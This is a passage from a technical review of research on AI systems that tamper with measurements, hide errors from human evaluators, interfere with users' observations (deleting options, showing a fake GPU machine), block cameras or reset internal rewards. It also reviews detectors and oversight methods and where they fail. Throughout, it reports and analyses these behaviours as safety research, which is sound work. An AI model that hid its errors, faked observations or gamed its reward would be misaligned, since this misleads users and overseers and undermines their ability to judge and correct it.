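- The untrusted set has 20,000 examples without correct labels. In 40% the diamond is there and all measurements are positive, in 10% all are positive because of tampering, in 35% all are negative, and in 15% they disagree.

Training on the trusted set alone does not resolve the vault's ambiguity, because "the diamond is there" and "the measurements are positive" fit every label equally well. Training on the untrusted measurements is worse in one respect, because 2,000 of the 10,000 examples with only positive measurements are fakes, and the detector learns to report that the diamond is there in those too.

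The technique that did best on most of the datasets relies on tampering that fooled only some of the sensors. When one measurement shows a diamond and another does not, somebody has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal state, to separate these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. They hoped that successful tampering would look similar to failed tampering inside the network, and sometimes it did, but on one dataset the probe did worse than the simplest baselines. Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, is meant to exploit an internal variable for the diamond that would explain why the measurements agree. It helped on the vault dataset but not on the other three. No technique reliably came close to a detector trained with correct labels.

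These experiments used fixed collections of programs, with no agent trying to gain anything. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* points out that an agent in training would have a reason to avoid leaving inconsistent measurements, which the best technique learns from. Someone other than the AI can also cause inconsistent measurements. If a thief attacks three cameras and an honest AI manages to protect only some of them, the cameras would disagree, just as they would if the AI had tampered with only some of them.

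Roger and colleagues think that tampering detection would let people oversee AI systems on many tasks with concrete, short-term outcomes. Their example is a power plant whose AI operator might hack the meters or secretly buy electricity and resell it. They make an exception for research whose value people can judge only once it has succeeded. One reader of their post doubted that designers could build enough independent measurements for most important tasks.

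### Reading the answer from the network

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model still represents the right answer when it gives a wrong one. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes to read the correct answer from the models' internal state.

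They scored the results by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosive positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. For example, if the score were 0.5 in untruthful contexts and 0.9 in truthful ones, the probe would reach about 0.86. On questions harder than those in its training data, it recovered 75%. A separate anomaly detector flagged untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 0.95.

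Part of the detector's success may have come from the character's name. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the original two characters, Alice and Bob, with 16 truthful and 16 error-prone ones. They built detectors from the easiest quarter of the questions and tested them on the hardest quarter, with names that had not been used to build the detectors. With 32 names instead of two, detection got worse or stayed about the same on every dataset but one.

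Their better detectors, which had access to unlabeled examples from the test set, averaged between 0.78 and 0.94. On tasks other than arithmetic, average scores for one of the two models were below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the methods might help where mistakes do little harm, but need to improve before anyone relies on them where the stakes are high.

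Newer methods do better on the related problem of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. ARC lists this problem as a clean test for detecting unusual mechanisms. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) makes many small random changes to a network's weights. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, the network's errors on them should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its error doesn't move with that of any trusted example. On language models, this method detected several kinds of backdoor with an AUROC of at least 0.98, even when an attacker had disguised the network's internal activity.

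Keenan and colleagues attribute this success to the fact that a stealthy backdoor has to use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behavior. A model that predicts camera tampering may have no such separate mechanism. It could use the same knowledge of light and lenses to predict a picture of a diamond as a real one. ARC calls backdoors much more artificial than the distinction it ultimately wants to draw.

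In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) test a method called ACE on the tampering benchmark. ACE starts by learning several concepts that all fit the training labels but disagree on some new, unlabeled inputs. In the vault, these might be "the diamond is there" and "the cameras show a diamond". ACE performs competitively on the benchmark without using any untrusted measurements. Separating the concepts is most useful when someone can then investigate a case where they disagree, for example by opening the vault.

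### Feedback from people who see part of the state

Designers can also have people judge outcomes instead of answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of behaviors, a model learns a reward function that explains their choices, and the AI trains to maximize that function. Earlier theory assumed that the people saw everything, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when they do not.

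Let $G$ be the true total reward of a sequence of states. The evaluator sees only observations, forms a belief about the states behind them, and prefers the sequence with the higher expected $G$ under that belief. The choice is noisy. If $D$ is the difference in expected $G$, the evaluator picks the better-looking sequence with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta D}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistent the choices are. With $\beta=1$ and $D=1$, the probability is 0.73. Enough comparisons reveal every such difference, so ordinary RLHF learns how good each sequence looks to the evaluator.

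Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software while an evaluator reads a log. The assistant can skip a difficult installation, attempt it and log any error, or attempt it and hide any error. When the log shows nothing, the evaluator has to guess whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. For illustration, suppose success is worth 3, a logged failure −1, a hidden failure −3 and skipping 0. In the table, the easier job has a trusting evaluator, who assigns a probability of 0.2 to a hidden failure, and the harder job has a suspicious one, who assigns 0.9.

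| What the assistant does | True value, works half the time | How it looks to the trusting evaluator | True value, works one time in ten | How it looks to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −2.7 |
| installs and logs errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| installs and hides errors | 0 | 1.2 | −2.4 | −2.1 |

With the trusting evaluator, the assistant learns to hide errors, although logging them has a higher true value. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With the suspicious evaluator, the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, because honestly skipping it would look like a cover-up. They call this overjustification, which means sacrificing real value to avoid seeming worse than one is. They compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how much they worked, leaving no time to plan next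 steps.

They prove that at least one of these failures occurs whenever the observations are a fixed function of the states and RLHF replaces a truly optimal policy with a suboptimal one that looks better. The proof is short. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true value of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its apparent value. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates it and $E^-$ the average underestimate, so that

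$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi)$$

If the new policy has a lower true value $J$ and a higher apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$, then either $E^+$ has risen or $E^-$ has fallen. Deceptive inflation is defined as a rise in $E^+$ together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, and overjustification as a fall in $E^-$ together with a lower $J$.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls $J_{\text{obs}}-J$ the evaluation error, and restates the result as a condition that a worse policy can look best only if its evaluation error rises by enough to offset the true value it loses. In the table, hiding errors on the easier job loses 1 point of true value and adds 1.2 points of evaluation error. This suggests limiting how much an agent can change the error.

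In simulations of the software example, assistants switched between hiding and logging errors exactly where Lang and colleagues' theory predicted. The evaluator in these results does not know which policy produced the log. A perfect reasoner who did know would work out the policy's average value without looking at the log, so the apparent and true values would be equal.

### Working back from feedback to values

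If designers knew what evaluators believed, they could correct for those beliefs by working out which values, combined with them, would explain the evaluators' choices. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes recovers $G$ exactly, apart from a constant that does not affect behavior, and sometimes leaves both good and terrible goals consistent with the choices.

Suppose an evaluator sees a clean image and gives a probability of 0.9 to a clean room and 0.1 to a dirty room behind a picture. A visibly dirty room is worth 0. Let $a$ be the value of the clean room and $b$ the value of the covered-up dirty one. Comparisons reveal that the clean image is worth 0.9 to the evaluator, so

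$$0.9a+0.1b=0.9$$

The true values $a=1$ and $b=0$ fit, but so do $a=0$ and $b=9$, which would make an agent cover the lens. Even if designers knew the evaluator's belief exactly and collected unlimited comparisons, they could not tell these goals apart.

Suppose the evaluator also watches videos in which the robot was near the camera just before the clean image appeared. The evaluator then thinks a picture is as likely as a clean room, and the evaluator's comparisons give these videos a value of 0.5. This adds a second equation, $0.5a+0.5b=0.5$, and the only solution to both equations is $a=1$, $b=0$. The extra videos help because the two states have different probabilities in them than in the earlier videos.

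The general condition uses two matrices. $\mathbf{B}$ turns the values of state sequences into the values an evaluator expects after each observation, and $\Gamma$ turns rewards on single states into values of whole sequences. Feedback determines $G$ up to a constant exactly when

$$\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma=\{0\}$$

The kernel of $\mathbf{B}$ contains every change to $G$ that the evaluator's beliefs average out to zero, such as lowering $a$ by 1 and raising $b$ by 9 when clean images always come with the same belief. The image of $\Gamma$ contains every change that some reward on states could produce. If a nonzero change belongs to both, no amount of feedback can reveal it. Even if they share only the zero change, several rewards on single states may give the same $G$, but these rewards all favor the same behavior.

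Lang and colleagues also prove that when the condition holds, small errors about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in $G$. The less the beliefs vary between videos, the smaller the errors about them have to be. In the example, suppose designers think the belief in a clean room after the robot was near the camera was 0.53 instead of 0.5. They infer $a \approx 1.01$ and $b \approx -0.07$, which are close to the true values. Now suppose that belief was really 0.88, almost the same as the 0.9 in the other videos, and designers think it was 0.91. The error is still 0.03, but they infer $a=0.7$ and $b=2.7$, which wrongly rates the covered-up room above the clean one.

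In four small experiments on installing software, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the theory had predicted an ambiguity that could have led to the wrong policy. Their evaluator was a program whose beliefs they knew exactly. For real people, they consider it unrealistic to specify a probability for every possible sequence of states.

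*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs with a shorter list of features. It cites an early experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from video. Some gave the hand good ratings because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only hovering in front of the ball. A designer who knew about this mistake could treat those ratings as praise for grasping instead of hovering.

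Suppose the features are (grasping, hovering) and the evaluator rates the misleading video at 5. The true features are (0, 1), but the evaluator believes they are (1, 0), so the rating implies that grasping is worth 5 and leaves the value of hovering unknown. If the evaluator finds another video unclear, believes its features are (0.5, 0.5) and rates it at 2.5, then hovering must be worth 0. The two ratings determine the value of hovering even though the evaluator has never clearly recognized it.

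Lang and Forré prove that feedback determines the value of every behavior if designers can write each behavior's true features as a weighted sum of feature lists that the evaluator believed at some point. They call such a belief model complete. Here $(0,1)=2\times(0.5,0.5)-(1,0)$, and the same weights applied to the ratings give $2\times2.5-5=0$. Feedback can therefore determine the values even if the evaluator is wrong about every video, provided that the evaluator's beliefs vary enough and the designers know them.

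The designers also have to know what really happened, because a belief model has to list each behavior's true features as well as the ones the evaluator believed it had. In the vault, the missing feature is whether the diamond is there. Lang and Forré suggest obtaining features from the internal state of a large pretrained model. These features can differ from the evaluator's, as long as a linear translation turns them into the evaluator's features, consistently with what the evaluator believes about each observation. If the resulting model is also complete, it can be used in place of the true one.

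This proposal still depends on choosing the right variable from a network. A model might have one feature for "the video shows a grasp" and another for "the hand holds the ball". If a designer used the first, they would record the hovering hand as (1, 0), just as the evaluator did, and the calculation would give hovering a value of 5.

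## Why an assistant that values states may still interfere with a human's observations

Lang and colleagues showed that people who see only part of the world can end up rewarding an assistant for hiding its errors, because training then favors work that looks good. One remedy is to have the assistant maximize the same utility over states as the person it helps, so that looking good is not rewarded in itself. Assistance games model this arrangement, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* that such games resolve RLHF's incentives for deceptive behavior. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that this is only partly true, because an assistant that shares a user's goals perfectly may still do best by hiding things from them or showing them things that are not there.

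### Two players with one utility function

In a partially observable assistance game, a human and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows exactly what the reward depends on, such as which type of computer they prefer, so the assistant has to infer this from what the human does. Neither player sees the whole state. Each gets separate observations and can act in ways that change what the other observes. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected reward.

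One observation is at least as informative as another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it without knowing the state. A sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy, for example, because anyone can blur the sharp one but the copy lacks the detail needed to restore it. An assistant's action interferes with observations if some other action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward while giving the human a strictly more informative observation. A robot that blocks the camera while mopping is therefore not interfering if it has no equally good way to mop without blocking it.

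Sharing a utility function with the user does remove one motive for an assistant to hide errors. Suppose an assistant tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, the user runs the experiment only after a successful installation, for an expected value of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its errors.

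Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the human's observations always determine the assistant's, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. Replacing each interfering action in an optimal pair with its more informative alternative leaves the reward unchanged, because the human can reduce the new observation to the less informative one and act exactly as before.

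### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

The argument fails when the assistant knows something the human does not, because the human may be unable to reproduce the blurring. In the main example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming graphics chips. There are ten versions. The list shows the user which are available, while the assistant knows which are compatible with the user's other software. The assistant can delete any versions from the list before the user sees it. Installing a version that is both available and compatible is worth 1, and anything else is worth 0.

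The optimal assistant deletes every incompatible version from the list. The user can then pick anything left and always get 1, without knowing about the deletions or decoding anything. With the full list, the user has to guess among the available versions. In the paper's formal version of the game, every combination with at least one working version is equally likely, and guessing yields about 0.53 on average. Leaving the list alone has the same direct effect on the world and is more informative by the definition above, so the deletions count as interference. Every optimal pair of policies includes some interference.

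This seems to contradict the earlier point that free information never makes a lone planner with a correct model worse off, but Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by also defining interference for whole policies. A shortened list is less informative to someone who doesn't know how the assistant shortened it, but someone who knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions can learn from the same list which versions will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy does not interfere under this second definition.

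The assistant also doesn't need to delete anything if it can send the user everything it has observed, since it could leave the list complete and add a note about compatibility. The theorem assumes that messages take no effort to read and that the user understands them. Emmons and colleagues doubt that these assumptions will always hold, and expect interference to matter even for assistants that can send text.

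*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that an assistant can share the user's reward and have a way to warn them, yet still fail to prevent harm if they misunderstand the warning. In its example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf, which is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. The robot can detect a failing bracket, but the operator cannot. The operator gives a failing bracket a probability of 0.3, so the grab seems worth $0.7\times430-0.3\times840=49$. The robot can request a check, which subtracts 100 from the reward. If the operator understands that the robot asks only when there is danger, they stop the grab. If they treat the request as routine, they approve the grab anyway, so the load falls and the robot gains nothing by asking.

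### Showing a false option to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere because it needs information that the human has. Suppose a user chooses between two computers for a job. Sometimes the choice is between a machine with a graphics processor (GPU) and one built around its ordinary processor (CPU), and sometimes it is between two CPU machines, one with an Intel chip and one with an AMD chip. Getting the preferred machine is worth 1. Later the assistant chooses between a GPU and a CPU machine for the user, and the right choice is worth 10.

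When both machines are CPU machines, the assistant can make one of them look like a GPU machine. If it shows the truth, the user picks their favorite brand and gets 1, but the assistant doesn't learn whether the user prefers CPUs or GPUs. It has to guess later, which is worth 5 on average if either preference is equally likely, for a total of 6. If it shows the false option, the user's choice reveals the preference, so the later decision is worth 10. The user has an even chance of getting their favorite brand, which is worth 0.5 on average, for a total of 10.5. With these odds, showing the false option gives the higher total whenever a correct later decision is worth more than 1.

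This result assumes that the user considers only the immediate reward of each choice. An optimal user could instead follow a convention, such as choosing the first machine to signal a preference for GPUs and the second to signal a preference for CPUs. This convention also totals 10.5 without a false display, but Emmons and colleagues find it implausible because the user would have to ignore which of the two machines they prefer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives some reason to think that players could learn such conventions. It describes algorithms by which a human and an assistant that sees only the human's actions can learn near-optimal policies together.

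Letting the assistant send messages to the user doesn't remove this incentive, because the user has the missing information. If the user can also send messages to the assistant, they can pick their favorite brand and tell the assistant their preference, for a total of 11. Emmons and colleagues prove that when messages can go both ways, at least one optimal pair of policies involves no interference of either kind, even if the user takes every observation at face value and considers only immediate rewards.

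They argue against having the assistant simply ask, because an assistant with many decisions to make would have to ask constantly. This argument is weak for a stable preference like this one, which the assistant needs to ask about only once, but stronger if the assistant has many different preferences to learn.

### Withholding detail from someone who makes mistakes

Human error gives the assistant an incentive to interfere even when neither player has private information. For example, a user must run a command with one of two flags. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual page, which reveals the right flag and its value, or a short summary, which reveals only the right flag.

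The user chooses by the same noisy rule as the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' analysis, where $\beta$ measures how consistent the choices are. With $\beta=1$, a user who sees the full page picks the right flag 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. For a user who sees the summary, the right flag always has an expected value of 4, and the user picks it 98% of the time.

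| User's consistency $\beta$ | Expected value with full page | Expected value with summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (very noisy) | 2.60 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| no errors | 4 | 4 |

The assistant has no incentive to withhold the full page if the user makes no errors, and it has an incentive to show the full page if the user is noisy enough. Emmons and colleagues prove that, for any single decision, extra information does not lower the expected reward when $\beta$ is small enough (that is, when the user is noisy enough). A communication channel makes no difference here, because neither player has anything to tell the other.

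The paper explains the example by saying that a long manual page is easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include the page's length. The modeled user makes more mistakes with the full page because the page sometimes shows that little is at stake. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real people do better with less information.

In *Should I stay or should I show?*, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026) trained a system to decide when to show people supporting information, such as a machine-learning prediction, before they classified something. In two user studies, people did better than, or about as well as, they did when they made that decision themselves. The benefit varied between tasks, perhaps because people followed advice less often when they had not asked for it.

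*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies an algorithm that has the same goal as the person it informs and picks which facts to show. In an exercise based on about 1,500 homes, a simulated decision-maker did better with ten facts chosen for each home than with all 43. The paper also compares people who know how the algorithm selects facts, and so learn from what it leaves out, with people who take the selection at face value. A selection rule that is ideal for the first group can do arbitrarily badly for the second. The theorem about whole policies is therefore less reassuring to a designer, because a policy may be highly informative only to users who know what it is.

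### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopping game to measure the trade-off between passing on information and destroying it. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The user sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant can hide products but cannot send messages. The user then chooses among the remaining products by the noisy rule. For any fixed number of hidden products, the assistant does best by hiding those with the lowest second quality, counting any it can't see as 0.5. The researchers ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

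When the assistant had no private observations, each additional hidden product lowered the average reward. The more second qualities it saw, the more products it had to hide to maximize that reward. With two private observations and a user who chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which made the choice for the user. As the user became more reliable, hiding four products lost too much of what the user knew.

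The averages can be calculated exactly in the limiting case where the user always picks the best visible product and the assistant sees all five second qualities. The average is 1.33 if the assistant hides either no products or four, since one player then decides alone. It rises to 1.42 if the assistant hides two or three, because each player has half of the information and both affect the choice. These figures assume a user who follows a formula and an assistant that already knows the best products to hide, so they don't show whether a trained assistant would learn to interfere.

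### When a person's decisions affect the state

A causal influence diagram shows why a utility over states leaves these incentives in place. None of the games has an arrow from the user's observation to the utility, so the assistant gains nothing directly from a pleasing picture. But there is a path from the assistant's action to the user's observation, then to the user's decision, the state and the utility. The cleaning robot had a similar path when it could look at the image and decide whether to clean again, but here the user makes the later decision and may not know what the assistant knows. A designer could remove the path only by making the user's decisions irrelevant to the outcome, or by having the assistant ignore its influence on them.

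The same difference in knowledge can lead an assistant to act without asking the user. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows which version of the operating system the code suits, and the user knows which version is running. The best expected reward is 1 if the assistant always waits for permission, but 1.75 if it runs code for one version immediately and asks only about code for the other. The paper also proves that adding a limited communication channel can make an optimal assistant defer less often, even though the channel never lowers the expected reward.

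Emmons and colleagues stress that all the interference in their optimal solutions is for the human's benefit. They avoid the word "deception" because interference leaves a human who knows the assistant's policy less certain but not systematically wrong. The human can still form calibrated beliefs, meaning that events the human considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

The less favorable reading is that most users will not know the assistant's policy. They see a list with versions missing, or a GPU machine that doesn't exist, and an assistant with bad goals could produce the same screen. So could a well-meaning assistant that misjudged what the user wanted, for example by deleting an incompatible version that the user needed for another machine. The proofs assume that the user and the assistant share one reward function and that the assistant plans correctly, but the user can't check either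 assumption from the screen.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes looking beyond a model's output to test whether it favors a falsehood only when the falsehood benefits it. For example, a model that has traded stocks on inside information protects its gains by denying the trade, whereas a model that made no such trade gains nothing by falsely admitting to one. If a model favors only the first falsehood, this is evidence that the benefit of misleading someone contributes to its preference. The assistant with the false GPU machine would show the same pattern, because it has a reason to use the false display only while it does not know the user's preference. The test can therefore help establish that an assistant gains by misleading the user, but not whether the user also gains.

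Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. This would affect their three examples differently. A note reading "incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them, would leave the CUDA user just as likely to install a working version. A link to the full manual page would let an error-prone user make the harder choice. A warning that the GPU machine may be fake would defeat the purpose of showing it, because the user might then choose by brand, so the assistant would have to ask its question openly.

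## Experiments with trained agents that can tamper

Most of the results so far are proofs and calculations about agents that plan perfectly, but trained agents make mistakes in modeling the world and choosing actions. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave trained agents a way to tamper, but no published experiment appears to compare observation-based and model-based utility in otherwise identical agents. The closest experiment replaces the reward an agent receives with a learned prediction of that reward. Agents that practice inside learned world models already score their plans with such predictions.

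### How a world-model agent scores its plans

Dreamer is a series of such agents from Google DeepMind. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, which handles more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks.

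At each step, Dreamer 3's world model combines the latest image with a running summary of the past. The result is a list of numbers, $m_t$, that serves as the agent's belief state. From $m_t$ the model reconstructs the image and predicts the reward:

$$\hat r_t = R(m_t)$$

The model can also predict the next $m$ from an action without another image. A second network, the actor, learns what to do from predicted 16-step sequences of these states. A third network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow.

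The actor therefore learns by maximizing a score computed from modeled states, as it would with a belief-based reward. But training fits $R$ to the rewards the agent has received, not to whether it has done the task. Suppose a program gives the cleaning robot a reward of 1 whenever its camera shows a clean room, and in 100 training steps the room was dirty but the robot had taped over its lens. It received 1 every time, so an accurate predictor gives those states a score of 1. The belief state might represent the hidden dirt perfectly, but $R$ learns to give the same score with or without dirt once the tape is on.

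In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train an agent called Dreamer 4 in three separate stages. They first train a world model on videos, then fit a reward predictor to a fixed dataset, and finally train a policy inside the world model while keeping it and the reward predictor fixed. The agent obtained diamonds in Minecraft, which takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the game during training.

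This order gives designers a chance to remove tampered examples before they fit the predictor, and the agent can't add new ones. The predictor could still learn to score the image instead of the room. Dreamer 4's training also penalizes the policy for departing from behavior learned from the dataset, which should make the policy less likely to reach states where the image doesn't match the room.

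### Plans that exploit errors in a model

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an agent misled by an error in its world model, which generates the replies of a text adventure game. When the agent tried dancing in a closet, the model generated a reply that dancing was impossible there, but added ten points to the score. The agent concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried singing next. A utility function computed only from the predicted state of the closet would have had no basis for awarding points, because the model predicted that the dance had failed.

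A designer might hope for a model that is coarse but safe, meaning that it overlooks some differences between policies but never prefers the worse of two. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is usually impossible. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ if the world follows transition model $T$. A learned model $T'$ is exploitable if, for some pair of policies,

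$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

For example, mopping might really be worth 0.8 and taping 0, while a model that wrongly counts taping as cleaning values mopping at 0.8 and taping at 0.9. The paper proves that, for large enough sets of policies, a model avoids every such reversal only if it ranks all policies in their true order or gives them all the same value. The theorem doesn't show that training will find a reversed pair or that the mistake will matter much. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out a relaxed form of exploitation.

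Learned reward models make similar errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a model trained on images and text to score an agent's progress on an assembly task from its observations. A policy trained only on these scores earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. The reward model often signaled success too early, so the policy could score well without altering any sensor.

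### Blocking a camera to score twice

*MONA* (2025) includes a gridworld called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent has to push a box into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver more than one box. Each delivery earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. For example, an agent would earn 0.90 for delivering one box in 10 steps, but 1.75 for blocking the camera and delivering two boxes in 25 steps.

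*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original researchers' released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. MONA trains the agent to consider only the short term, while an overseer who looks further ahead approves or disapproves of each action. With a perfect overseer, MONA produced no camera-blocking and the intended behavior in 99.9% of cases.

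Scoring hidden states instead of observations would not by itself fix this task. The agent earns points for boxes that are actually in the hole, so a model-based utility that counted those boxes would give it just as strong a reason to block the camera. The designer wants exactly one box delivered, but the reward doesn't include that limit, so the designer used the camera to enforce it.

MONA's overseer needs foresight that a real overseer may lack. Heath replaced it with two learned classifiers, one predicting intended behavior and the other predicting hacking, and rewarded the agent based on the difference between their predictions. The best agent again did not hack, but it completed the task in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The short training also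 makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe.

### An internal need that one action can satisfy

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests tampering with an agent's internal state. Its agents receive a reward for the task and a second reward for satisfying internal "needs", loosely modeled on hunger. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a follow-up to that paper, gives the details. Each need $n_k$ lies between 0 and 1. Needs can grow over time, and events such as seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door reduce them. With weights $w_k$, the internal reward is the fall in total drive from one step to the next:

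$$V(n)=\sum_k w_k n_k^2,\qquad r_t=V(n_t)-V(n_{t+1})$$

The tamper action resets the needs without changing the outside world, as if the cleaning robot could erase its record of the dirt.

In DoorKey, a gridworld task that involves picking up a key and opening a door, agents solved 2 of 80 runs when the tamper action was available and 71 of 80 when it was not. The 80 runs covered two rates at which needs grow, each with and without a normalization step in training.

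| Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved without the tamper action | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

None of these four designs resisted the tamper action. In a replication where each use of the action subtracted 0.01 points, agents solved the task in 3 of 20 runs when the action was available and in all 20 when it was not. In another task, KeyCorridor, they solved none of 20 runs with the action available, compared with a predicted 6, and all 20 without it. Agents that received only the task reward also solved all 20, so in this task an internal reward that the agent could fake was worse than no internal reward.

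According to Metoyer, solving the task was still the optimal policy under the combined reward. This failure depends on how the agents learn, so analyzing what an ideal agent would gain by tampering would not have revealed it.

Metoyer then asked whether an automated search could find a more resistant reward. The search used 1,560 training runs to choose the weights, the effect of each event and the rate at which each need grows. The chosen reward worked well until the agents could reset their needs. With the reset available at no charge, they solved 4 of 20 runs of a larger DoorKey grid, compared with 20 of 20 without it. The average success rate over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with only the task reward. (That last comparison used different random seeds, and Metoyer had not planned a statistical test for it.)

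The agents had little to gain from the reset. Every need starts at 0.5 and all the weights in the chosen reward are positive. The internal rewards in an episode add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, $V(n_0)\approx0.64$. Agents with the reset averaged 0.637, and those without it averaged 0.592 by acting in the world.

Unlike the rats with electrodes, they also didn't press the button compulsively. Late in training, they used it on 7.9% of steps, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would use it on 14.3%. A likely reason for the collapse is that the first reset uses up the reward for picking up the key and opening the door, because those needs never grow back. Only the task reward is then left to guide the agent towards the goal, and the rest of its behavior stays close to random.

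The search could not select against the reset because that action was not available to the agents during the search. Metoyer recommends including the exploits that designers anticipate, but this would not cover exploits they fail to anticipate. Metoyer also classifies the reset as tampering with the input to a reward function, as Everitt and colleagues define it. Their argument that an agent cannot expect to fool itself does not apply to these agents, because they learn to maximize a reward read from their later internal state, which an action can edit directly. A reward for having opened the door in the modeled world would not change when the agent reset its needs.

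### Replacing received reward with predicted reward

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It uses four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, each with a fault that lets an agent earn reward without doing what its designers want. For example, a robot arm gets 50 extra points for staying in one small region for 15 steps.

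One comparison trains agents that differ only in the source of their reward. An ordinary agent learns from the reward it receives. A second agent first fits a reward model to data without tampering, then freezes the model and learns from its predictions. An "oracle" agent learns from the true reward, as a reference.

The ordinary agents learned to exploit the faults. The agents with a frozen reward model matched the oracle's true performance in five of the seven tasks. One of these tasks adapts Everitt and colleagues' gridworld of rocks and diamonds. Its switch changes the reward the agent receives for moving a rock to the goal area from −1 to 10, but doesn't change a frozen model's prediction. This supports the advice to evaluate future states with the current reward function.

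However, the frozen model scores the state as the agent observes it, which is a serious limitation when the observations are false. In the tomato-watering task, stepping into a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, similar to a delusion box. Agents with the frozen model earned more observed reward than they could have by actually watering tomatoes, while their true performance fell.

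The frozen model also failed in a task where crossing a certain tile is penalized only if a supervisor is present. The designers want the agent to avoid the tile either way, but nine of ten agents did worse than the worst oracle agent. In one of the ten runs with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy exploited errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.

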